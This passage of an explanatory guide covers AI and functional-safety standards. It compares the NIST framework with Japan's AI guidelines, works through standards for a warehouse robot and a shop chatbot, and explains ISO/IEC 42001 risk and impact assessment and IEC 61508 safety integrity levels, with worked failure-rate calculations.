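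The first, NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, compares definitions. It lists the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as "safe" and "fair", with the nearest Japanese wording beside each. The American definition of validation comes from ISO 9000, and those of reliability, accuracy and robustness come from ISO/IEC TS 5723.

The Japanese guidelines did not define validation, explainability, interpretability or privacy, and did not clearly mention resilience, the ability to withstand unexpected events and fail gracefully. NIST does not define human-centric AI, education, fair competition or innovation. NIST defines safety as a property of the system, which should not endanger people, property or the environment under defined conditions, while the Japanese guidelines define it as a company's duty not to harm people or their property. An engineer can more easily test a system against NIST's definition,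 because the "defined conditions" can go into a test plan.

The second crosswalk compares what the two documents ask companies to do. For NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, the institutes took 39 topics from the playbook that accompanies the American framework. They listed the relevant passages from both sides and noted any difference in emphasis. They found differences in six topics:

| Topic | What the American framework adds | What the Japanese guidelines add |
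|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | Red teaming, in which testers attack the system | |
| Deployment | | Incentives for reporting problems after release |
| Retiring a system | Responsibilities and procedures for doing it safely | Information for those affected after use ends |
| Diversity of staff | Expertise from several disciplines | |
| Drift, a gradual change in performance | Regular monitoring to detect and respond to it | |
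| Pre-trained models | Monitoring for bias, privacy and other problems; documented controls on suppliers | More detail on security, including poisoned models |

For the other 33 topics, the entry is "No differences noted", which NIST explains does not mean that no differences exist. Some of these entries understate the differences. For example, "Secure and resilient" has this entry, although the first crosswalk had found no clear mention of resilience in the Japanese text. The topic's reference to the main Japanese text also points to the eighth principle, education and literacy, instead of the fifth, security. This looks like a mistake, and the references to the appendix do point to security measures.

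A company that relies on the crosswalk should therefore read the passages themselves before deciding that it has covered the Japanese guidelines. Both crosswalks also date from the first edition of the guidelines, which the ministries have since revised twice. The 2026 edition cites NIST's three categories of bias in a note, whereas the first crosswalk listed no categories of bias for the guidelines.

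NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* can help a company choose ISO standards. It lists two comparisons dated August 2025, one of NIST's framework with ISO/IEC 23894 and one with ISO/IEC 42005. Going from Japan's guidelines to NIST's framework and then to ISO relies on two approximate matches in a row, so this route is useful for finding documents but provides poor evidence of compliance.

### Example: a warehouse robot

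Suppose a company builds a wheeled robot that carries shelves around a warehouse where people also work. The robot has a camera and a neural network trained to detect people.

The robot can injure someone, but whether AI is part of a safety function depends on the design. If the robot brakes only when the network detects a person, the network is part of the safety function, because the robot can crush someone's foot if the network misses them. The company would then have no published AI requirements to conform to, only a Technical Report and a draft. If a conventional safety-rated laser scanner stops the robot whenever anything comes too close, and the network only helps it slow down early or choose a better route, a missed detection delays the robot by a few seconds and the network is not part of the safety function.

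The second design is the better choice for a first product. A scanner cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, so the robot will often stop unnecessarily. But the company can use standards that certifiers already know to show that the stopping function is safe.

The answer to the third question is easy to miss. The closest sector standard, ISO 3691-4, comes from the committee for industrial trucks, not the one for robots, and it covers driverless trucks, including mobile robots of this kind. If the company later adds an arm, it will need the robot standard ISO 10218 as well. There is no general-purpose model in the product. Assuming that no customer or law has named anything else, the company ends up with this list:

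1. *ISO 12100*, on risk assessment for machinery, before anyone fixes the robot's speed and weight.
2. *ISO 3691-4*, for the requirements on the vehicle as a whole.
3. *ISO 13849-1*, on the safety-related parts of control systems, for the scanner, the brakes and what connects them.
4. *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, for advice on keeping the network's mistakes away from the stopping function. The company should also follow the draft of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The comment period on the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.
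5. *The ISO/IEC 5259 series*, on data quality, *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2*, on testing AI, and *the ISO/IEC 24029 series*, on the robustness of neural networks, for the detector itself.
6. *ISO/IEC 29100*, because the camera films employees all day.
7. *ISO/IEC 42001*, if customers start asking for it or the company develops more AI products.

If the company insists on letting the network control the brakes, item 4 moves up to second place. The company should then talk to a certifier before building anything, because DIN's entry describes TS 22440-1 as a companion to existing functional safety standards. TS 22440-1 will not replace those standards even after it is published.

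### Example: a customer-service chatbot

Suppose an online shop buys access to a large language model and uses it to answer questions about orders and refunds. The chatbot cannot move anything, so the answer to the first question is no and the second question does not apply. That answer would be less reassuring if the shop sold medicines or gas heaters, because bad advice could then hurt someone. Machinery standards would not help with that risk, and the shop should address it in the impact assessment.

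No sector standard obviously fits the shop. A bank would find little more, because SC 42's project for financial services is only a newly approved proposal for a Technical Report on what standards the industry needs. The fourth question matters most for the shop. In Japan's terms it is a provider, but MIC and METI expect providers to handle safety themselves if they adjust or retrain a model. A shop that fine-tunes the model on its old customer emails therefore takes on some of a developer's work.

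The shop's list, again assuming that nobody has named a standard, would be:

1. *ISO/IEC 42005*, to work out who could lose out from a wrong answer. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) describes it as covering foreseeable applications too, so the shop should include customers who ask the chatbot about things other than orders.
2. *ISO/IEC 23894*, to decide what to do about each risk, such as passing any refund over a certain amount to a member of staff.
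3. *ISO/IEC 27001 and 27701*, because the chatbot can see names, addresses and purchases.
4. *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2*, to plan tests of the whole chatbot, including its instructions and its connection to the order database.
5. *ISO/IEC 24970*, once ISO and IEC have published it, for the logs that would settle a dispute over what the chatbot promised. Until then the shop can design its own logs with the draft in mind.
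6. *ISO/IEC 42001*, last, unless the shop starts selling the chatbot to other businesses.

Before the fourth step, the shop should ask its supplier for test results, known limitations and notice of any change to the model. An update can change the chatbot's answers even if the shop has changed nothing, which is one reason to adopt regular monitoring for drift from NIST's framework.

The standards that would fit the chatbot best are still drafts. In June 2026, SC 42's members were considering a committee draft of ISO/IEC TS 25568, on the risks of generative AI. ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, on the quality of systems that turn text prompts into text, had only reached the preparatory stage.

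### Where IEEE standards help

IEEE writes standards separately from ISO and IEC, and some of its projects cover subjects that SC 42 has barely started on. IEEE's *Active PARs*, a list of its current AI projects, includes P3157, on testing computer vision models for vulnerabilities, which would suit the robot's detector. P3157 was due before IEEE's review committee on 21 October 2026. P3419, on evaluating large language models, and P3511, on managing the risks of generative AI, are relevant to the chatbot, but both were still drafts.

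P3395, the most ambitious, concerns safeguards against malicious use and "rogue" AI, making it one of the few standards projects to address severe risks directly. It too is a draft, and according to IEEE's summary, it will describe the applications generally, not in detail.

### Common mistakes

ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers guidance rather than requirements, according to the testing company Nemko's page about the report. A supplier may still advertise a product as certified to it, and a buyer who sees such a claim could ask which of the report's methods the engineers applied.

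A draft standard can easily be mistaken for a published one. The cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) warns that the text may change and cannot be called an International Standard until it is published. Yet DIN's *Artificial intelligence* entry for the same document already uses the number "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" next to the label for a European final draft, so a year in the number does not prove publication. As late as June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) still noted that the text was not final. A developer can build to a draft, but should record the version used and allow time to recheck the work when the final text is published.

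The most serious mistake is to accept an organisational standard as proof that a product is safe. The shop's model supplier could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while the chatbot invents a refund policy, and a certified robot maker could still set its scanner to react too late. A buyer who receives such a certificate should also ask for the product's test results.

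## Setting up an AI management system and assessing risk and impact

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for organisations that develop, provide or use AI, but doesn't set a safety level for their products. A company that follows it decides who is responsible for its AI, works out what could go wrong, chooses measures to address those risks and checks whether they work. Two guidance documents help with the hardest parts: ISO/IEC 23894 on managing risk and ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing how an AI system affects people.

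The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) adopts the text of ISO/IEC 42001 word for word.

### What each clause requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and a company can work through them in any order.

| Clause | Decide | Do | Keep on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | The company's role for its AI systems; whose expectations matter; what the management system covers | Set up the system and keep improving it | The scope; a description of the system |
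| 5 Leadership | The AI policy; who is responsible for what | Provide staff and money; tell employees about the policy | The AI policy |
| 6 Planning | Which risks are acceptable; objectives; controls | Define how to assess risks and impacts; get managers to approve the remaining risk | The assessment and treatment processes; the controls; the objectives |
| 7 Support | What skills people need; what to communicate, when and to whom | Train or hire people; control versions of documents | Evidence of competence |
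| 8 Operation | Criteria for each process | Run the controls; repeat the assessments | The results of every assessment and treatment |
| 9 Evaluation | What to measure, how and when | Audit the system internally; have top management review it | Measurements, audit results and review decisions |
| 10 Improvement | Whether a failure has a cause that needs removing | Correct the failure and check that the correction worked | Each failure, the response and the result |

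Under clause 5, top management can delegate the work but must adopt the policy itself. The policy must include a commitment to meet all applicable requirements, including those in laws and contracts.

Clause 8 also covers work done by suppliers. A company that pays another firm to label its training images, for example, must keep control of that work as far as it matters to the management system. The company also has to repeat its assessments "at planned intervals", which it chooses itself. A significant change, such as retraining a model on new data, calls for a new assessment sooner.

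Internal auditors must be impartial, so an engineer cannot audit their own work. When auditors find a failure, the company must look for its cause and check whether the same problem exists elsewhere.

SC 42 plans a guide to implementing ISO/IEC 42001, to be numbered ISO/IEC 42003. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists guidance of this kind among the committee's recent additions. A guide cannot add requirements to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company does not need to wait for it before implementing the standard.

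### The 38 controls

A control is any measure, such as a test, a policy or a device, that changes a risk or keeps it at its present level. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under ten objectives.

| Part of Annex A | Objective, in brief | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | Give AI work direction from management | 3 | Review the AI policy regularly |
| A.3 Internal organisation | Make people accountable | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
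| A.4 Resources | Know what each system depends on | 5 | Document the data and computers used |
| A.5 Impacts | Assess effects on people and society | 4 | Keep assessment results for a set period |
| A.6.1 Development guidance | Design systems responsibly | 2 | Document the development process |
| A.6.2 Life cycle | Set requirements for each stage | 7 | Log events, at least while the system is in use |
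| A.7 Data | Understand how data affects the system | 5 | Record where data came from |
| A.8 Information | Help others understand the risks | 4 | Let outsiders report harm |
| A.9 Use | Use AI responsibly | 3 | Keep to the intended use |
| A.10 Other parties | Divide responsibilities clearly | 3 | Check that suppliers fit the company's approach |

A company does not have to use all 38 controls in Annex A. It first works out which controls it needs to address its risks, then compares them with the annex to see whether it has missed any. If it needs a control that isn't in the annex, it has to add that control.

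The result goes into a *statement of applicability*, a document that lists the necessary controls and gives the reasons for including or excluding controls. A company can exclude a control if its risk assessment shows no need for it and no law or contract requires it. An auditor can then see which controls the company excluded and challenge the reasons.

Annex B gives advice on every control, and a company does not have to justify ignoring any of it. This matters because many controls require a document or a process rather than a result. For example, the verification and validation control in Annex A requires a company to define its measures and the criteria for using them, but Annex B only recommends evaluating the system against those criteria. A few controls do require a result. A company that applies the data quality control, for instance, must ensure that its data meets the requirements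 it has set.

### How ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000

ISO 31000 gives guidance on managing any kind of risk in any organisation. Its three main parts cover principles, the framework within which a company manages risk, and the process of assessing and treating risks. ISO/IEC 23894 follows the same clause structure and adds advice on AI. Where the general guidance needs no change for AI, it refers the reader to ISO 31000, so a company needs both documents.

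ISO/IEC give extra advice on five of the eight principles. On involving stakeholders, they suggest that people affected by automated decisions can help define what counts as fair and where a human should oversee the system. On keeping risk management up to date, they note that some systems keep learning in use and that laws and customers' expectations change. Past data may be scarce because the technology is new.

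Another practical addition is that a company should keep an inventory of where it develops or uses AI, since it cannot manage the risks of a model that nobody knows about. A second is that when AI replaces an existing system, the company can compare the risks of the two. For example, it can assess whether a warehouse robot is more dangerous than the forklift trucks it replaces, as well as whether the robot is dangerous at all.

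The company begins by defining the scope and context of the process and the *risk criteria* it will use to judge how serious a risk is. It then identifies risks, estimates their consequences and likelihood, and compares the results with the criteria. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* describes two lists the company can use to identify risks. One covers objectives that AI may affect, such as fairness and maintainability, and the other covers sources of risk, such as a high level of automation, a complex environment and poor training data.

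Deussen (2022), in *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894*, gives seven options for treating a risk. Deussen, a Microsoft standards officer, was an editor of both ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42005. A company can:

- avoid the activity
- take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity
- remove the source of the risk
- change its likelihood
- change its consequences
- share it, for example through insurance
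- knowingly retain it.

The second option makes sense here because ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. Launching a product early is a risk in this sense. The option would look odd in a machinery safety standard because safety engineers usually use "risk" to mean only the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC warn in a note that the two meanings often cause confusion. A robot maker will come across both, because ISO 12100, the machinery standard, uses the safety engineers' meaning. The company should write at the top of each risk register which meaning it is using.

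### How ISO/IEC 42005 deals with people

An AI system impact assessment is a formal, documented evaluation of how a system could affect individuals, groups and society. The final draft of ISO/IEC's standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers how to set up the process, then what to record.

The company decides when to assess, how much of the system to cover and who is responsible. It also defines two kinds of use that need special attention: *sensitive uses*, which could have a significant adverse impact on people, and *restricted uses*, which are limited by law, contract or the company's own policy. A company can use a short assessment to sort its systems and reserve the full one for those it considers high-risk, provided it documents what "high-risk" means.

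For each system, the company describes the intended uses, the data, the model, where the system will be used and who is affected. It then records the benefits and harms, what happens if the system fails, and the measures the company will take. An annex to the ISO/IEC text contains a template for all of this.

The company also has to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is unintended use that results from the predictable behaviour of intended users, such as a hurried worker overloading a robot. A company that looked only for this kind of misuse could miss the theft of a model, because a criminal who steals one is not an intended user. The advice on societal impacts in ISO/IEC 42001 is broader and includes analysing how "actors" could misuse a system.

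The company has reason to consider a new assessment when the system, its users, its surroundings or the law changes. It should do the assessment before making a change, while the results can still affect the decision.

### Risk to the company and harm to others

Deussen compares definitions of risk by asking "Risk to whom?" By his account, ISO/IEC 23894 is about risks to the organisation and covers effects on individuals and society as part of those risks. ISO/IEC 42005 focuses on the people affected.

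A risk register that counts only a company's own losses can understate harm to other people. Suppose a robot injures a worker and the manufacturer has to pay compensation. If the manufacturer is insured, its loss may be small, and the risk will look well treated in such a register even though the worker's injury is just as bad. Harm to people who never complain, such as job applicants who don't know that a model rejected them, can also go unnoticed.

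The trade association techUK distinguishes the two assessments differently in *Why consider AI system impact assessments*. It says that impact assessment identifies foreseeable effects and risk assessment sets strategies for dealing with them. This division is useful, although an impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 also records measures against harm.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment and consider its results in the risk assessment, which must cover consequences for the organisation, individuals and society. The organisation does not have to give the three equal weight. A sensible company will score each risk by the most severe of the three, because with an average, a small financial loss would lower the score of a risk that could cause serious injury.

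ISO/IEC 42005 has annexes on using it with each of the other two documents, though a company can seek certification only against ISO/IEC 42001.

### Example: the warehouse robot from start to finish

Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot has chosen the safer design, in which the laser scanner controls stopping and the neural network only helps the robot slow down early. The scales and figures below are invented because ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes none.

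**Scope.** The company defines the scope as "development, sale and support of the warehouse robot, including its person-detection software". This excludes a chatbot that the accounts department uses.

Under its risk criteria, the company scores the severity and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. A risk that scores 10 or more is unacceptable, and one that scores between 5 and 9 needs a director's approval.

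In trials, the network often misses people who crouch to reach low shelves. The scanner still prevents a collision, but the robot brakes hard from full speed, and boxes can fall off the shelf it is carrying. Boxes fall in 15 of 3,000 test stops, or 0.5%. The company expects its robots to make about 1,000 such stops near a person each year, so it expects about five falls. To be cautious, it assumes that every fall hits someone.

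**Treatment.** The company first halves the robot's speed where people work, from 2 metres per second to 1. To stop from speed *v* within distance *d*, a robot must decelerate at *v*²/2*d*. Over one metre, the required deceleration falls from 2 metres per second squared to 0.5, so the boxes experience a quarter of the force.

No boxes fall in another 3,000 test stops. When *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Here that is at most about 0.1%, or one fall a year. This risk is still unacceptable, so the company also fits bars across the open sides of the shelves. The bars hold back everything except small items.

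| Risk: goods fall on a person after a hard stop | Severity | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 4 (permanent injury) | 4 (several times a year) | 16 |
| With lower speed | 4 (permanent injury) | 3 (once a year at most) | 12 |
| With lower speed and bars | 2 (first aid) | 3 (once a year at most) | 6 |

The company also retrains the network on more pictures of crouching people. It doesn't count this in the score, because it cannot be sure how many people the retrained network will miss.

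**The impact assessment.** The matching entry describes the same problem from the workers' side:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| People affected | Warehouse workers, especially those who crouch at low shelves; temporary staff with little training |
| Harm | Injury from falling goods; stress from robots that brake at the last moment |
| Benefit | Less pushing and lifting |
| Foreseeable misuse | Workers remove the bars to pick goods faster |
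| Measures | Lower speed; bars; a sensor that stops the robot from moving if a bar is missing |
| Reasons to reassess | New shelves, a higher speed or a different type of warehouse |

The sensor was not in the risk register. The company thought of it only when considering how workers would behave, and now has to add it to the register too.

**Controls and evidence.** In its statement of applicability, the company lists the lower speed, the bars and the sensor as its own controls because Annex A contains no such engineering measures. From Annex A, it includes the verification and validation control, which covers the braking tests, and the monitoring control, which covers counting hard stops at customers' sites. It excludes two controls on responsible use because customers operate the robots.

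The company keeps the test logs, which record the software version and load for each test, the drawings of the bars, the speed setting in the released software, and the director's signed approval of the remaining risk. It also keeps a monthly count of hard stops. If the total passes 1,000 in a year, the estimate of one fall a year no longer holds and the company has to redo it.

### How much to take on

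A company can apply ISO/IEC 42001 to everything it does or to one product. Covering one product is quicker and gives the company a chance to learn, but shared work becomes harder to manage. If a central data team prepares the training images but is outside the scope, for example, the product team has to treat it much like an outside supplier. Covering the whole company avoids this problem but can produce a system so general that it helps nobody. A good compromise is to begin with the most dangerous product and expand later. Companies may be tempted to begin with the easiest product instead, so a buyer should check that the product they want is in scope.

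A company that already follows ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, should build on it when adopting ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. The two share their clause numbers and much of their wording, so the company can reuse its procedures for document control, internal audits, management reviews and corrective action. It will have to add the parts specific to AI. *What is an AIMS?*, a page from Japan's certification scheme for management systems, lists impact assessments, the AI life cycle and data handling among the features that distinguish an AI management system.

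The company should adapt its security risk scale before reusing it, because a scale designed for data leaks and computer failures may not cover harms such as a broken arm or an unfair rejection. A firm without ISO/IEC 27001 can start from scratch or, if it already follows the quality standard ISO 9001, as many manufacturers do, build on that.

A small firm that wants to claim conformity cannot skip any of clauses 4 to 10. It can still save a lot of work:

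- It can keep fewer and shorter documents, since the amount may vary with the organisation's size and complexity.
- One person can hold several roles, and the firm can hire an outsider for the internal audit if nobody on the staff is impartial.
- It can exclude controls that it does not need, with a sentence or two of justification for each.
- It can use an existing channel for reporting concerns.

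If no customer wants a certificate, a small firm may do better to start with an impact assessment and leave ISO/IEC 42001 for later. ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on impact assessments, costs 181 Swiss francs. That is little compared with the cost of the staff time a full management system takes.

### No fixed level of acceptable risk

The main criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is that a company can follow it carefully and still approve a dangerous product. The company must have criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but it writes those criteria itself. Its own managers then approve whatever risk remains.

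The robot maker set its limit at 10. If it had chosen 20, a director could have approved the original robot, which scored 16, and the company could still have conformed to the standard. The managers who approve a risk may also profit from the product, while the people who could be hurt work for someone else and have no say in the decision.

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can cite a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, which says that ideas of risk vary between industries and that each organisation should first adopt one that suits its context, such as the definition safety engineers use. The same limit would hardly suit both a film recommendation system and a surgical robot. According to Annex D of the standard, organisations should also manage safety for the system as a whole, not separately for the AI, and it is "essential" to combine the AI management system with the relevant general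 or industry standards. On this view, the limits should come from industry standards and the law, and the management system makes sure that someone applies them.

This answer works well for the robot maker. The company must obey machinery law whatever score its director accepts, and its AI policy must include a commitment to do so. The answer is much weaker for products without an established safety standard. For example, the developer of a very capable general-purpose model could set its own criteria for a risk as serious as help with a biological weapon. Annex D is also only informative, so a company can claim conformity without following its advice on combining standards.

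The lack of a limit on acceptable risk is therefore reasonable in a standard for every kind of organisation, but it makes conformity weak evidence of safety. Buyers can partly compensate by asking to see a company's risk criteria and the highest risk its management has accepted. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require companies to publish either, but a company with sensible limits has little reason to refuse such a request.

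### Signs of a system that exists only on paper

A management system can produce excellent documents that nobody uses. The best way to check whether the system works is to pick a recent change to the product, such as a new version of a model, and ask for everything connected with it. A working system will have a risk assessment from before the release, test results for that version and a decision by a named person. An assessment written after the release cannot have influenced the decision.

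Other signs are fairly easy to spot:

- The company has never recorded a failure. Real projects go wrong, and clause 10 requires records of what happened and what the company did.
- Every treatment lowers the score to just below the limit, with no test or measurement to explain the new number.
- The statement of applicability gives the same reason for every exclusion.
- Top management's reviews contain no decisions, although clause 9 requires decisions on possible improvements and changes.
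- Nobody has checked whether the controls work. ISO/IEC warn in the definition of a control that it may not have the effect that people assume.
- Engineers have never heard of the AI policy.

None of these signs proves that a company is careless. A new system may have few recorded failures because it has just started. But if several signs appear together, an inspector should ask the engineers when an assessment last delayed a release or changed a design.

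## How functional safety works and why learned software is hard to fit into it

A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 sets its own limits on risk. IEC 61508, the basic standard on functional safety, is stricter because it sets numerical limits on how often a protection system may fail. Engineers have long known how to build hardware and conventional software to this standard, but they find it much harder to do so with software that learns from data. Most of the standard's methods depend on someone having written down what the software should do and being able to read how it does it.

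### Hazard, harm and tolerable risk

In functional safety, *harm* means physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a moving robot, and *risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. A robot moving around a locked, empty warehouse is still a hazard, but the risk to people is close to zero.

No machine is free of risk, so engineers call a machine safe when the remaining risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains that the limit of *tolerable risk* depends on the situation and on what current technology can achieve. The limit can therefore become stricter as technology improves. A robot without sensors might have been tolerable when sensors were rare and expensive, but it would not be once every competing robot has them.

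Two common tests help to set the limit on tolerable risk. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a company keeps reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Under GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains that authorities, companies or society set the limit, depending on the sector. IEC 61508 does not specify one.

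### Remove the hazard first

The IEC 61508 series puts the ways of reducing risk in order of priority:

1. *Inherently safe design*, which removes the hazard or makes it smaller.
2. *Guards and protective devices*, such as a fence or an automatic brake.
3. *Information for users*, such as warnings and instructions.

Japan's 2017 draft guidelines covered the first two under the names "intrinsic safety" and "functional safety".

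Kinetic energy illustrates the first step. A body of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of ½*mv*². A 200 kg robot therefore has 225 joules at 1.5 metres per second, but cutting its speed to a third, 0.5 metres per second, cuts its energy to a ninth, 25 joules. Reducing the weight is much less effective, because the robot would have to weigh about 22 kg to have 25 joules at 1.5 metres per second.

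The lower speed is inherently safe only if the robot cannot go faster, for instance because of its motor and gears. If software limits the speed, the limit is a protective function, because a software fault could bring back all 225 joules. A slow robot can still crush a foot or trap somebody against a wall, so the company has to consider more than energy.

Slowing down has a drawback too, because a 30-metre trip takes a minute instead of 20 seconds. Many companies will prefer to keep the higher speed and add a device that stops the robot when someone is near. This is the second step, and functional safety begins here because people now rely on the device to work. Warnings come last because they depend on people reading, remembering and obeying them, and a visitor to the warehouse may do none of these.

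### From a hazard to an integrity level

IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. The current edition, from 2010, has seven parts. A company must meet the first four to claim conformity, while the other three contain examples and guidance. For the 200 kg robot, the work would go roughly as follows, with invented figures:

1. *Analyse the hazards.* The company considers the intended use and foreseeable misuse. It finds that the robot could hit a worker who steps out from behind a shelf.
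2. *Decide how much risk is tolerable.* The company settles on one collision in 5 million hours of operation.
3. *Specify the safety function.* The *IEC61508 Guide*, a basic introduction to the standard, separates what the function does from how likely it is to do it. Here, the robot must stop before it touches anyone, and this must almost never fail.
4. *Allocate the integrity.* People step in front of the robot several times an hour, so a failure to stop would soon cause a collision. The stopping function may therefore fail dangerously no more than once in 5 million hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour.
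5. *Design, check and maintain it.* Engineers build the function to that level, test it and have it assessed. After the robot is in use, they collect data on failures and replace parts that turn out to be unreliable.

The fourth step gives the function one of four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). The bands below come from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), which adopts the first edition of Part 7.

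| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures for one machine running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The robot needs SIL 2. If the company adds a soft bumper that prevents nine out of ten injuries, the stopping function can fail ten times as often, so SIL 1 is enough as long as no single fault can disable both.

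Hourly failure rates suit functions that machines need often or all the time. For rarely needed functions, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, the standard uses the probability that the function fails when it is needed. At SIL 1 this probability is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

The highest levels are for functions whose failure could kill many people. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, gives examples from the Copenhagen Metro. The interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, and the train speed control are at SIL 4, while the doors are at SIL 3.

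A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor to the brakes. Suppose the robot's scanner fails dangerously 4 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, its controller 1 × 10⁻⁷ times and its brakes 6 × 10⁻⁷ times. Each rate alone is low enough for SIL 2. But the robot fails to stop if any one of the parts fails, so the rates add up to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is only SIL 1. A buyer of a "SIL 2 scanner" therefore also needs to know the failure rates of the controller and brakes.

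IEC 61508 contains little about deliberate attacks. A company must consider them in its hazard and risk analysis, but IEC (2026) refers readers to other standards, such as the IEC 62443 series, for security requirements.

### Random and systematic failures

A *random hardware failure* happens when a part wears out or breaks, as when the contacts of a relay weld together. Nobody knows when a particular relay will fail, but a manufacturer can estimate how often relays fail by testing thousands of them. Engineers use these estimates when calculating the SIL. They can also fit two relays, since both are unlikely to break on the same day.

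A *systematic failure* has a definite cause in the design, manufacture, instructions or operation, and it recurs until someone removes the cause. All software faults are systematic because software does not wear out. A program that mishandles an input will do so every time and in every copy, so adding a second computer that runs the same program does not help. Even programs written by different teams can share a fault if the teams worked from the same faulty specification.

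When engineers built safety functions entirely from hardware, they worried mostly about random failures. As they used more software, their focus shifted to systematic failures. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) describes two kinds of requirement that resulted. Components must stay below a maximum probability of random failure, and engineers must use particular methods to avoid systematic errors.

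The methods become more rigorous as the SIL rises. They include structured specifications, coding rules, reviews, tests and, for the most critical software, mathematical proofs. A team that writes SIL 3 software usually follows the methods that the standard recommends for that level rather than measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁷, and an assessor accepts this as a reason to trust the software. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that this is the opposite of normal practice for hardware.

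The approach is reasonable for code that people write, though nobody can prove that a particular set of methods produces a particular failure rate. It is much less suited to neural networks, because engineers could follow every coding rule when writing the training program and still get a network that fails to detect people who are crouching.

### What IEC 61508 advises about AI

The 2010 edition contains very little about AI. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, Part 3 makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and recommends against it at every higher level. A company can still use a technique that the standard recommends against, but it has to justify the choice and get the assessor to agree.

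The advice may also be narrower than it sounds. The index of the Indian edition of Part 7 lists the technique as "Artificial intelligence fault correction", which suggests a program that helps a system recover from faults rather than a neural network that looks for people. The advice still shows how cautious the committee was, but it includes no method for developing such a network. ISO/IEC note that some other functional safety standards do forbid AI outright.

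A third edition is likely to be published in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Until then, the 2010 edition remains current. National committees voted on the enquiry draft of Part 3, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), between February and May 2025, and voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026.

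The new Part 3 will add requirements on regression testing, the repetition of old tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken. It will also have an annex of guidance on "data driven systems". The annex could cover machine learning, but IEC's summary of the changes does not mention AI, and the annex on data in the enquiry draft was about systems that engineers configure with application data, such as a controller that reads its speed limits from a table. Developers have little reason to delay a project in the hope that the new edition will include a way to certify a neural network.

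### How much failure-free running is enough?

If nobody can review a network's logic, a company could try to measure the network's failure rate instead. Part 7 has an annex with a short calculation for doing this with existing software, such as operating systems and compilers.

Suppose a stopping function fails dangerously at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without such a failure is e^(−*λt*). If this probability is 5% and the company sees no failures in *t* hours, it can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *λ*. Setting e^(−*λt*) = 0.05 gives *λt* = ln 20, or about 3, so the company needs about 3/*λ* hours without a failure. For 99% confidence, it needs about 4.6/*λ* hours.

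To support a claim of at most one dangerous failure per million hours, the company needs about 3 million hours of operation without one. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would take 125 days to accumulate those hours. If one dangerous failure occurs along the way and the company keeps counting, the total it needs rises to about 4.7 million hours.

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of Part 7 gives the hours for every level. The last column below converts those hours for the same fleet.

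| Level | Failure-free hours (95% confidence) | Failure-free hours (99% confidence) | Time for 1,000 robots (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 125 days |
| SIL 2 | 30 million | 46 million | 3.4 years |
| SIL 3 | 300 million | 460 million | 34 years |
| SIL 4 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342 years |

These figures are for the strict end of each band. With 300,000 hours, a company could already show a rate below 10⁻⁵, the upper limit of SIL 1, but with no margin. IEC has revised the annex for the third edition, adding explanations and examples, so a company planning such a claim should check the new text.

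SIL 1 and perhaps SIL 2 are within reach of a large fleet. But the calculation is valid only under several conditions:

- *The failures must be independent.* If one cause, such as a new style of work jacket, can make every robot fail in the same week, 1,000 robots provide much less evidence than the total hours suggest.
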